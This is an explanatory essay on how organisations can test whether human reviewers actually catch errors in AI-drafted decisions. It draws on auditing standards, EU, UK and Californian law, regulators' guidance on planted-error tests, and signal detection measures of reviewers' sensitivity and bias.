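# Testing whether human reviewers of AI output can detect its errors

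## When a human review step exists but does not work

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. The reviewer may correct the output, reject it or pass it to someone more senior. Banks, hospitals, insurers and public offices use such reviews to guard against their AI systems' mistakes, and some laws now require them. An organisation can usually prove that the review takes place, but it is much harder to prove that the reviewer would notice a wrong output. Ordinary business records seldom show whether they would.

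In an invented example, a city office decides applications for housing support. An AI system reads each application with its attachments and drafts a decision to grant or refuse support, with an amount and a paragraph of reasons. Irene Falk, a caseworker with eleven years in the office, approves or changes every draft before it goes out. The organisation chart lists her as the responsible person, and she holds a certificate from a two-day course on working with the system. Over one quarter she handled 3,600 drafts, about sixty a day, and changed 72 of them. The software logged every approval with her name and the time.

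Suppose the system sometimes mistakes a one-off back payment of wages for regular monthly income, and so drafts a refusal for a family that should get support. Falk's manager does not know whether Falk would notice, and Falk does not really know either, since nobody tells her about the errors she has missed.

Falk's review of the AI's drafts is what auditors call a control, a step in a process meant to prevent errors or catch them before they do harm. The log shows that she rejected or changed 72 of 3,600 drafts, an override rate of 2%. To answer the manager's question, we also need her hit rate, the share of wrong drafts that she catches, and her false alarm rate, the share of correct drafts that she wrongly rejects or changes. Both depend on how many drafts were wrong, which the log does not record. The same log could therefore reflect very different performance. If the AI got 72 drafts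 wrong and Falk overrode exactly those, her hit rate was 100% and her false alarm rate was zero. If the AI got 180 wrong and she overrode 36 wrong drafts and 36 correct ones, she caught only one error in five.

Somebody has to know which drafts are wrong to tell these possibilities apart, and one way to arrange this is to plant errors. The manager takes an application whose right outcome the office has already established, alters the draft so that it counts a back payment as monthly income, and slips it into Falk's queue. The manager keeps a private record of which drafts are wrong, called the answer key. This test is particularly useful for machine output because people tend to accept what a machine gives them without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias. Falk's eleven years of experience may or may not protect against it.

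### Design and operation

The vocabulary for this problem comes from the auditing of US company accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of public companies to assess every year whether their controls over financial reporting work, and requires the auditors of larger companies to give their own opinion. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the rules for these auditors and inspects their work. The PCAOB adopted its rule on controls, *AS 2201*, in 2007 under an older number.

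Under this standard, an auditor must assess both the design effectiveness and the operating effectiveness of a control. Design effectiveness is whether the control would prevent or detect material errors if people with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as prescribed. Operating effectiveness is whether the control operates as designed and whether the person performing it has the "authority and competence" to do so effectively.

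The auditor therefore assumes competence in the design test but has to establish it in the operating test. The housing office could easily pass a design test, because a competent caseworker with the file open, seven minutes per draft and the right to reject would probably catch a misread back payment. To find out whether Falk would catch it in practice, the auditor has to test how the review operates, not just study a flow chart of the process.

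Under the PCAOB's standard, a control can count as effective even if it sometimes deviates from its design. The PCAOB also describes internal control as a process subject to lapses in human judgment. The greater the risk that a control will fail and that a material weakness will result, the more evidence the auditor needs. This risk depends partly on the competence of the people involved, changes in the volume of work, and whether the control relies on an individual or is automated. A person approving sixty machine-written decisions a day would warrant fairly close scrutiny on those grounds.

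The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are inquiry (asking people what they do), observation, inspection of relevant documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor repeats the control on the same items to see whether the result is the same. Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works.

### Why the inspectors had to spell it out

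All this was in the rules from 2007, but auditors kept accepting much weaker evidence. They did so especially for management review controls, the kind of control most like Falk's job. In these controls, a manager compares figures produced by other people or systems with what he or she expected, investigates large differences, and then signs.

The PCAOB's *Observations from 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) covers inspections of 309 audits by eight large firms. In 46 of them, or 15%, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the client's internal controls. Another 50 audits had lesser deficiencies in the same area. In 39 of the 46 audits, the firm also lacked support for its opinion on the financial statements, because auditors who trust a company's controls do less direct testing of its accounts. In the 2011 inspections, the share of unsupported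 opinions on controls rose to about 22%.

Some audit teams tested a management review by reading meeting notes to verify that the right people attended and discussed certain account balances. Others only asked the reviewer about the review, or looked for the reviewer's acknowledgement that it had happened. In one case, a chief financial officer and a controller reviewed variances without a set threshold above which anyone had to document an explanation. The PCAOB inspectors thought that staff losses, workload and poor training at the audit firms had contributed to these problems.

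A year later, the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warned auditors about these habits. Its most important point for Falk's log is that verifying a reviewer's sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" about whether the control is effective. The alert also repeats the standard's caution that an auditor must test a control directly, and cannot infer that it works because other audit procedures found no misstatements. If no family has appealed against a refusal this quarter, the drafts may all have been right, or the families may not have known that the office had misread their wages. Under the standard, a clean record can reasonably lower an auditor's estimate of the risk, but it cannot replace a test of the control.

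The 15% figure shows that trained auditors regularly took proof that a review had happened as proof that it worked, contrary to their written standard. It is not a failure rate for human reviewers, because the inspectors were judging the auditors' evidence. The PCAOB stressed that a deficiency did not mean the client's controls were inadequate, and some of those managers may have been excellent reviewers.

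Audits still fall short in testing review controls. According to the SEC's *An Investor Protection Call for a Commitment to Professional Skepticism*, a 2024 statement from the US securities regulator, the testing of management review controls had the highest deficiency rate in audits of internal control over three annual inspection cycles. In the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), controls with a review element were again the most common problem in such audits, accounting for somewhat over a quarter of the deficiencies. In one example, similar to earlier ones, the audit team never evaluated the specific steps a reviewer took to judge whether the assumptions behind a valuation were reasonable.

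Overall inspection results have since improved a great deal. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent twelve years in the PCAOB's legal office, tracks the share of inspected audits by the four largest firms that lacked sufficient evidence for an opinion on the accounts or on the controls. The share was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, when the earlier trend would have led to between 14% and 17%. Kramer suspects that the regulator has grown lax since most of its board was replaced and its budget was cut, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. Fewer findings can come from better work or from a less demanding checker, and the count alone doesn't show which. The housing office has the same difficulty with Falk's 72 changes.

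For *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (2020), Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt interviewed accounting staff at eight public companies and, separately, their auditors. The staff said that auditors who feared a bad inspection kept asking for more detail on how each review had gone. The detail raised new questions, and the answers had to go on file as well. The staff saw little improvement in the controls as a result. They had to do the paperwork, and bodies representing auditors and finance executives supported the study, so the findings call for some caution. But the underlying difficulty is real, because a management review depends heavily on the reviewer's subjective judgment, as Fogarty and colleagues observe, and documenting that judgment in more detail does not improve it.

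### The ladder of evidence in the housing office

None of these rules was written for AI, but people are already adapting them to it. COSO, a private-sector body whose internal-control framework is widely used by US companies, commissioned *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* from Emett, Eulerich and colleagues (2026). They advise companies to treat AI outputs as claims that need validation, and warn that "assigning ownership without capability invites failure". To build that capability, they recommend training suited to each role and recruiting people who understand AI. Both are sensible, but neither shows whether a reviewer can detect errors, and Falk's certificate already attests to training.

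Suppose an auditor at the housing office works up the PCAOB's ranking, beginning by asking Falk how she checks income. She correctly explains that back payments do not count as monthly earnings. Her answer is useful evidence, because a reviewer who misstated the rule would be unlikely to apply it correctly, but it does not show that she applies the rule to the 47th draft of the day.

The auditor then sits beside Falk for a morning, and she opens the bank statements for every application. She may always do this, or she may be doing it because the auditor is there.

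The organisation chart, the certificate and the log show that an identifiable person approved each draft. Time stamps can also show that a reviewer did not read a whole file, because nobody reads forty pages in nine seconds. But if seven minutes passed between two approvals, the reviewer could have spent them reading carefully or doing something else, such as taking a phone call.

The remaining method is re-performance, and *Practice Alert No. 11* gives a worked example for a management review. At a company with four branches, the branch controller compares expenses each month with last year's figures and the forecast, looks into any difference above a set threshold, and discusses the results with the chief financial officer. The PCAOB staff suggest that the auditor first consider whether the threshold is low enough to expose errors that matter. For selected months, the auditor then repeats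 the analysis with the information the controller used and compares the findings. The auditor also observes some of the meetings with the chief financial officer or reads summaries of them.

This is a good test, and much better than checking signatures, but it is weak on assessing competence. The auditor is supposed to evaluate the controllers' competence partly from personal knowledge of them and experience with them in this and earlier audits. That gives the auditor an informed opinion of the controllers without measuring which errors they catch.

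In the example, expenses often differ from forecasts, so an auditor who repeats a few months of the analysis will probably find some differences that the controller had to deal with. A reviewer at the housing office has far fewer chances to show whether she can detect errors if the AI system is usually right.

Suppose the auditor draws forty drafts at random from those Falk approved, decides each application afresh from the file, and agrees with her on all forty. This is weak evidence that her review works, because someone who approved every draft unread could easily get the same result. If the AI errs in 2% of its drafts, a random forty will contain no errors about 45% of the time, and the unread approvals will then match the auditor's decisions perfectly. If the AI errs in only 0.5% of its drafts, this will happen about 82% of the time. When every sampled draft is correct, the auditor learns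 something about the AI but next to nothing about Falk, and this happens more often as the AI improves.

Re-performance is far more informative when it turns up a mistake. A single wrong refusal that Falk approved shows the auditor that she missed at least one, and a handful would be strong evidence that her review was not working. The PCAOB likewise says that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. An auditor could also enlarge the sample, but this would take a great deal of work. At the 2% error rate, re-deciding a thousand applications should turn up only about twenty errors that could show whether Falk was paying attention.

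Even then, the auditor can only compare the reviewer's judgment with their own, without knowing the correct answer. If the back payment appears in one line on page nine of a bank statement, the auditor may miss it too. If so, the auditor records the agreement between them in the working papers as evidence that the control is effective.

A capability test removes both problems. The tester gives the reviewer outputs already known to be right or wrong and counts how many of the wrong ones the reviewer catches. Twenty planted errors give Falk twenty chances to fail, however good the AI is, and the answer key does not depend on anyone's alertness on the day. How far a score on twenty items can be trusted is a statistical question, addressed later. The test is less realistic than re-performance, which uses the errors the AI really makes, in the proportions in which it makes them. Planted errors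 are limited to those the tester can imagine. If the tester plants misspelt names and the AI misreads wages, Falk can score perfectly and still let the wrong refusals through.

Auditors of financial controls use the term "precision" for how small or how specific an error a review can be expected to expose. Falk's review may be precise enough to catch a missing signature but far too imprecise to catch a misclassified payment, so a claim that her review works should specify which errors it can catch.

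### Cannot see, may not act, does not look

When a wrong refusal gets past Falk, one of three things has usually happened.

The caseworker may have been unable to see the error. She might not know how the rules treat back payments, or she might know the rule but not recognise a back payment in a bank statement. Or her screen may show only a monthly total, without the bank statement. In that case no caseworker could have caught the error, and the fault lies in the design of the review.

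A reviewer may see an error but be unable to act on it. The software might have a button to approve and none to reject. Probably more often, the reviewer can reject the output but is discouraged from doing so because, for example, a rejection needs a manager's consent, takes forty minutes of paperwork, and counts against the reviewer's daily total.

A reviewer may also miss an error she could have seen and acted on because she did not look. For example, she knows the rule, can open the bank statement with one click, and has the authority to reject the draft, but she approves it after fifteen seconds because the last two hundred were fine. Most of the harm from automation bias occurs in cases like this.

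This division closely matches the auditing rules. Under the PCAOB standard, a properly designed control is deficient in operation when it does not operate as designed, or when the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence. A reviewer who does not look at the output is not operating the control as designed. A reviewer who is not allowed to act on errors lacks authority, and one who cannot detect errors that a trained person would lacks competence.

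Human review can fail for different reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Training may help a caseworker who does not know the rule, but it does nothing for one who knows the rule and has stopped opening the files. The right to veto the AI's output does not help a caseworker who never notices its errors. An office that responds to every missed error with more training is guessing at why the caseworker missed it.

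What follows is mainly about reviewers who cannot see an error and reviewers who do not look. Lack of authority matters just as much to the family with the wrong refusal, but an auditor can learn a lot about it by reading the job description, trying the reject button, and finding out what happened to the last five caseworkers who used it. The first two failures are harder to find because both leave the same record, an approval with a name and a time. If Falk knows that twenty of today's drafts are a test, she will presumably open every bank statement, and her score will show whether she can see the errors. Only a blind test, in which she cannot tell the planted drafts from her ordinary work, can also show whether she looks.

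## What laws and standards require, and what documents can prove

The main laws on human review in the EU, the UK and California require a reviewer who is competent, has the authority to change the outcome and really considers the case. They do not explicitly require a blind test, and they mostly leave open how an organisation should prove that its reviewers meet these requirements. Records show that Irene Falk has the authority to turn down a draft, but not whether she can spot a wrong one.

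### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with human review mainly in Articles 14 and 26. Article 14 binds the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and Article 26 binds the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Both apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. If Falk's city is in the EU, her system is almost certainly one of them, because the list in Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to decide who may receive essential benefits.

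Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The provider must also supply it in a form that lets reviewers understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) single out this article as difficult to assess with traditional compliance testing in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

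Some of these points depend on the product alone. For example, an inspector can press the stop button and see whether the system stops. For the others, the provider would naturally offer the manual and training material as proof, but these show only that it explained the system's limits, not that any reviewer understood them. The word "enabled" also makes Article 14's requirement fairly weak, because the provider does not have to guarantee that Falk catches anything. A provider who had tested the system with a few dozen caseworkers and found that they caught most of its errors would have good evidence of compliance, even if Falk herself never opened a bank statement.

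Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. The article lists competence separately from training, which would be redundant if a course certificate were enough to prove competence. A court might still accept qualifications and experience as proof, as employers routinely do. There can be no case law on this until the article applies.

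A stricter rule covers AI that identifies people from biometric data such as their faces. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Two names on a form prove that two people signed it, but the second name adds little evidence if that reviewer could see the first one's answer.

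None of this binds the housing office yet. The high-risk rules for uses like Falk's were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Lawmakers attributed the delay to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time. Types of system already lawfully on the market by the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although the 2024 text of the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such systems comply.

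The omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. However, the Commission may now limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, for AI in regulated products where the product's own legislation protects people at least as well.

The change to Article 4 matters more to anyone hoping that the law will require proof of ability. This article, on "AI literacy", has applied since February 2025, so it is the only staff duty in the Act that the housing office already has. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026 they need only take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and the European Union added that they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers made the change to reduce the burden on organisations, especially small ones. Falk's two-day course would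 very probably satisfy the new Article 4, even if she learned nothing from it.

The AI Act names automation bias only in Article 14, which requires providers to enable reviewers to be aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that the system's design and the setting where people use it also cause the bias, and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address these causes. They question whether the law should have regulated the risk itself instead of awareness of it, and propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research.

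The housing office illustrates this objection. The provider may have written an excellent page on automation bias, but the city gave Falk sixty drafts a day. Article 14 gives some support to a deployer who argues that automation bias is the provider's problem. The best answer is probably that a reviewer who accepts whatever the machine produces lacks the competence that Article 26(2) requires, so automation bias is the deployer's problem too.

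### When human involvement counts as "meaningful"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies today, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The restriction does not apply if a human takes a meaningful part in the decision, so organisations have a strong reason to claim that one does. The European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that the oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

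The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tried to make this more concrete in a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The draft consists largely of questions for whoever designs the review, such as whether reviewers have, or can get, more information than the algorithm, and whether they can disregard or correct its data. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day, which the clocking-in times alone would not show.

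An office can answer most of these questions by looking at a reviewer's screen and permissions. If Falk's screen shows only a monthly income total, the office has its answer without testing her. The Dutch authority also warns against treating its tool as a checklist, because not every question fits every process.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reports that, beyond questions about design, the draft recommended monitoring how often reviewers override the algorithm and using "mystery shopping", in which an organisation feeds its reviewers deliberately wrong outputs to see whether they react. Mystery shopping is effectively a capability test. The authority published the final version in July 2025, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) describes it as practical help for organisations,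 so a Dutch office does not break the law merely by never trying mystery shopping.

An organisation that has human review may still struggle to defend itself if it cannot demonstrate that review, because the GDPR requires it to be able to demonstrate its compliance. In August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) urged the Dutch tax administration (the Belastingdienst) to draw up a plan for checking its automated selection tools, which pick out cases for further attention, against Article 22 and other rules. The Belastingdienst summarised the authority's concerns in its reply. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration had not yet been able to show that it did. Whether a review is missing or just cannot be demonstrated makes a large difference to the taxpayer but may make little to the organisation.

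The UK Parliament put the word "meaningful" into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The same test applies to law enforcement under the relevant part of the Data Protection Act, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), which also requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

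In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, says that in a meaningful review, a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". The ICO distinguishes this from decisions where the person applies the machine's result without considering whether it was appropriate.

The ICO looked at how employers use automated tools to sort job applicants. Most employers believed the tools only supported their managers' decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and selected the candidates. But the evidence the ICO saw indicated that the tools were often making the decisions. Managers focused on the high scorers and frequently seemed unlikely to look at the low scorers' answers at all.

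In the ICO's case study, the tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but studies only the green candidates and perhaps some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated. The employer could show an auditor a training record, full access to the files and a manager's click for every rejection, but its review of the red candidates, who most needed one, would still fail the legal test.

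Whether human involvement is meaningful must therefore be judged for each decision, not for the process as a whole. The ICO notes that one applicant can receive a proper human assessment while another in the same recruitment round does not. A document that describes the process cannot show which applicants received one. Under the reformed rules, employers who cannot ensure a meaningful review of every candidate can lawfully treat the decisions as automated and apply the safeguards for these, which include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it.

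The ICO is preparing more detailed guidance. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists criteria that include when the reviewer is involved, whether the reviewer can change the outcome, what training the reviewer has had and what data the reviewer can see. An organisation can document all four. The ICO took comments on the draft until 29 May, and the guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

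Regulators outside Europe have taken up the same idea. In September 2025, the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on meaningful human oversight of AI decisions. The resolution creates no legal duty for an office like Falk's.

California's privacy rules bind businesses and define human involvement more exactly than most. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant matters such as lending, housing and employment. Businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. These rules do not apply to a business if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, reviews and analyses the output together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

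Of California's conditions, a document can prove only the authority. The others concern what the reviewer knows and does. The European and British rules divide in much the same way:

| Requirement | Where it appears | What a document can prove | What takes a performance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means to override or stop the system | AI Act, Article 14 | All of it, with a demonstration of the function | Nothing |
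| Authority to change the outcome | AI Act, Article 26(2); GDPR guidelines; UK guidance; California | Nearly all of it, if managers also respect it in practice | Nothing |
| Measures to develop AI literacy | AI Act, Article 4 | All of it | Nothing |
| Understanding the system and interpreting its output | AI Act, Article 14; California | That someone explained it | Whether the reviewer can tell right outputs from wrong ones |
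| Awareness of automation bias | AI Act, Article 14 | That someone warned the reviewer | Whether the reviewer resists it |
| Competence | AI Act, Article 26(2); GDPR guidelines; UK guidance | Qualifications and experience | Which errors the reviewer catches |
| Real consideration of the case | GDPR guidelines; UK guidance; California | That the reviewer had the time and the file | Whether the reviewer looks, if the test is blind |

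The row on automation bias goes beyond what the Act strictly requires. Article 14 is about awareness, and a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still have it. A provider could reasonably claim that a warning in the manual meets the letter of the article, but it would be a weak way to pursue the article's stated aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

### What the draft standards add

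The EU relies on technical standards to turn the general wording of Article 14 into something a provider can follow. If the EU lists a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it has met the corresponding legal requirements. What testing the standard on human oversight requires will therefore matter a good deal in practice.

That standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN, lists the draft's publication date as 7 August 2026, five days after the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. The public could comment until 7 October. DIN sells the text for about €105, but the contents list is free.

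Clause 5.5.2 in the contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is titled "Testing for automation bias". This goes beyond the AI Act, which mentions only awareness of automation bias. The clauses before and after it also begin on page 21, so the requirement must be less than a page long. It is unclear from the title who should test whom. It could mean that the provider tries out the system on volunteers before selling it, or that the deployer tests its own reviewers at work.

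The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are drafting the *AI trustworthiness framework*. Its abstract makes the first reading a little more likely, because it names organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service as the main audience. If only providers have to test, the standard could improve the screen Falk uses without anyone testing Falk.

Two other clauses bear on the reviewer's ability. Clause 5.2.6 concerns the "review of oversight assignments", which suggests that somebody must reconsider from time to time who does the overseeing, though the title does not show what evidence they must use. Clause 5.8.5 sets competency requirements for manual reviewers in remote biometric identification, where AI recognises people at a distance, such as in camera footage. It is the only clause with the reviewer's competency in its title, and neighbouring clauses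 cover the reviewers' independence and documentation. The drafters seem to have addressed reviewers most explicitly in this field, where the AI Act already requires two of them.

The international draft ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is meant for all types of organisation and for the whole life of an AI system. Unlike the European draft, it therefore addresses deployers as fully as providers. Its twelve-week ballot opened on 24 November 2025, and the project was still listed at that stage in April 2026. It offers guidance, and following it would not give an office any legal presumption under the AI Act.

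### Checklists and empirical tests

Because the standards are unfinished, nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will check human oversight. Langer and colleagues expect the practice to settle somewhere between two extremes, a checklist and an empirical test. The checklist would translate Article 14 into items an auditor can tick, such as whether the reviewer has been told about the tendency to trust AI too much, whether the reviewer has received adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. In the empirical test, reviewers would monitor the system for a set period while testers record whether the reviewers detect faulty outputs, intervene when they should, and override correctly.

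The checklist is cheap, and auditors already work this way. A small company with no compliance department can at least use it to find out what it has to do. But a review can pass every item and still not work. Langer and colleagues add that no checklist is ever complete, because there is always another item to include, such as the reviewer's skills or the longest time anyone should spend on oversight without a break.

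An empirical test measures what the law is meant to ensure, but Langer and colleagues see several difficulties. Planning and interpreting the study takes training in psychology or a related field. A result from one setting may not carry over to another, because watching a self-driving car requires different abilities from checking credit scores. The organisation may have to repeat the test whenever the AI or the staff change. Some errors also have no agreed answer key. For example, several definitions of a fair decision cannot all be satisfied at once, so a tester must choose one before counting the unfair outputs a reviewer caught.

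Their short position paper gives no cost figures, and costs depend heavily on the test's purpose. A researcher who wants to know which kind of explanation helps reviewers in general needs many participants and probably several studies. The housing office wants to know whether its own caseworkers notice misread wages in its own files, so it hardly matters that the result would not transfer to a hospital. The need to repeat the test after each update is a more serious objection, because AI systems change often and an old score may describe how well a reviewer caught errors that the system no longer makes.

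Langer and colleagues also say that without a testable standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since an organisation could always explain afterwards why its form of oversight was the best available. They add that careful companies might hold back from using AI because they could not tell what the law required.

They propose starting with the checklist and adding an empirical test where its result is unclear. This is a sensible way to save money, but the trigger seems wrong for catching reviewers who do not look. Falk's office has a named reviewer, a certificate, a reject button and seven minutes per draft, so it would clearly pass and nobody would test the reviewer. The checklist is most useful when an office clearly fails, because the auditor can then stop, but a clear pass makes testing worthwhile, at least when the decisions are serious enough to justify the expense.

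The two approaches can also overlap, since a checklist can contain an item that requires a test. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, published one in May 2026. The institutions can use its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* to assess themselves. It followed a 2025 briefing in the EDPS's TechDispatch series on common misconceptions about human oversight and ways to improve it.

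Most of its roughly forty items concern arrangements an institution can document, such as written roles, training in automation bias and a maximum workload per shift. A few require evidence of performance. The EDPS suggests measuring oversight by "error detection rate" and by how often reviewers override the system. An institution can count overrides from its log, but the log does not record missed errors, and the EDPS does not explain in this item how to find them.

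The EDPS recommends regularly testing reviewers with planted errors, which it calls "anomaly injections", and recording how accurately and quickly the reviewers respond. The tests must not harm anyone affected by the decisions or impair the reviewers' performance. For example, a planted refusal that reached a real family would break this condition.

The EDPS also recommends periodically testing how reviewers decide without the system's support. This test alone doesn't show whether they catch the system's errors. If Falk decides twenty applications correctly from the files alone, she knows the rules and can read a bank statement. She might still approve a wrong draft of the same application, because she sees the draft's answer before working out her own. A good score without the AI and a poor score with it would point quite strongly to automation bias.

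Finally, the checklist includes sampling the decision logs, with 10% as an example. For Falk's drafts from the quarter, that would be 360. At a 2% error rate, an auditor would have to re-decide all 360 to find about seven errors, so the injections are much less work.

The EDPS did not design its document as a "formal compliance assessment tool", and the document does not specify how many errors to inject or what score reviewers must reach. An institution could therefore meet its testing provision by running one exercise and recording the results, even if the reviewers missed every error. Frequent catches by reviewers may also be a sign of a problem with the system, because the EDPS considers a system deficient if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly, and says nobody should put it into use until its developers have fixed it.

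### What documents do prove

Documents and a check of the reviewer's screen can establish that she has the authority to reject an output, enough time to check it, training in the task and access to the information she needs. Review cannot work reliably if the reviewer lacks authority, time or information, however able she is.

Time is the easiest to check. If the city raised Falk's quota to 300 drafts a day, she would have 84 seconds for each in a seven-hour day, and the auditor could conclude without planting any errors that the review was no longer a real check. The auditor could conclude the same about a lack of information if the office removed the bank statements from her screen, and either change would be a failure of design.

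The EDPS checklist covers reviewers' authority both on paper and in practice. The task description should state explicitly that the reviewer may override the system, and reviewers who halt it over a suspected fault should face no reprisals. The task description can prove that reviewers are allowed to override the system, but not that they can halt it without reprisals.

Training is a separate requirement, since a person can be competent without it. Falk might have learned to recognise back payments over eleven years without attending any course. Once Article 26(2) applies, an office that assigned an untrained reviewer would still breach it, whatever she scored in a test. The auditor should also distinguish a missing certificate from missing training, because the certificate may be lost and a colleague or the course provider may be able to confirm that she attended.

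An auditor can check all of this in a day or two, and it costs far less than testing the reviewers, so it makes sense to do it first. If Falk cannot open the bank statements, the auditor can fail the control that morning, and the office can wait to test with planted errors until it has repaired the screen.

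## How error detection is measured

After confirming that Irene Falk is allowed to reject a draft and can open the file, an auditor still has to find out how well she tells wrong drafts from correct ones. Psychologists have used signal detection theory to measure this kind of ability since the 1950s. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes a typical experiment in which the participant sees either a dim pattern or a blank screen on each trial and says whether a pattern was present. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying the oversight of AI in the same way, with an error in the output as the signal.

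Each draft Falk reviews has one of four outcomes. If the draft is wrong, she either overrides it (a hit) or approves it (a miss). If the draft is correct, she either overrides it (a false alarm) or approves it (a correct approval). Textbooks call the last outcome a "correct rejection", because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present, but that term is best avoided in an office where rejecting a draft means turning it down. The hit rate and the false alarm rate describe all four outcomes, because every wrong draft she doesn't override is a miss and every correct draft she doesn't override is a correct approval.

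The theory assumes that each draft gives the reviewer some impression that something is off. Wrong drafts usually give a stronger impression than correct ones, but the two overlap. A correct draft for a family with three part-time jobs can look stranger than a wrong one with a tidy monthly income. The reviewer objects when the impression exceeds a certain strength, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions from wrong and correct drafts, in units of their spread. With h for the hit rate and f for the false alarm rate, the formulas are:

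d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who overrides wrong and correct drafts equally often has a d′ of zero. The number c gives the position of the criterion, and a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to object. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) notes that these versions of the formulas assume that impressions of wrong drafts and of correct drafts are equally spread out. If impressions of wrong drafts vary much more, d′ is only approximate.

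### Ability and willingness to object

Suppose Falk's manager complains that she changes too many drafts, so she starts letting doubtful ones through and objects only when she is certain. She then catches fewer errors and raises fewer false alarms, although she reads a bank statement as well as before. If a newspaper later reports on a family wrongly refused support, she may start objecting to anything slightly odd, and both rates will rise. Someone who looked only at her hit rate might conclude that her ability fell and then recovered, but only her criterion changed.

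A reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything, which takes no skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) therefore holds the false alarm rate fixed in its model when comparing how well different arrangements detect errors.

People's willingness to object can change without any clear change in their ability to detect errors. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to accept or reject a computer's advice on which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. Each student judged 200 missions, and the advice was wrong in a quarter of them. For 67 of the students, a label showed whether the computer was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They rejected 64% of the wrong advice and 9% of the correct advice when the label was "highly", compared with 74% and 13% when it was "somewhat".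 Their d′ did not differ significantly between the two labels (1.80 for "highly" and 1.87 for "somewhat"), but their criterion clearly moved towards agreeing with the computer when the label was "highly".

The students also saw half of the missions with a fuller display of how the computer had arrived at its advice. Their average d′ was higher with this display, 2.15 against 1.81, but they rejected wrong advice hardly more often with it than without it, 73% of the time against 72%. The improvement came from accepting more of the correct advice, 91% against 86%. (One table in the original article swapped these last two figures, an error that Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft noted in *Correction* (2025).) An office needs to report the hit rate and the false alarm rate as well as d′, because d′ alone could show a real improvement in its reviewers while about as many wrong refusals went out.

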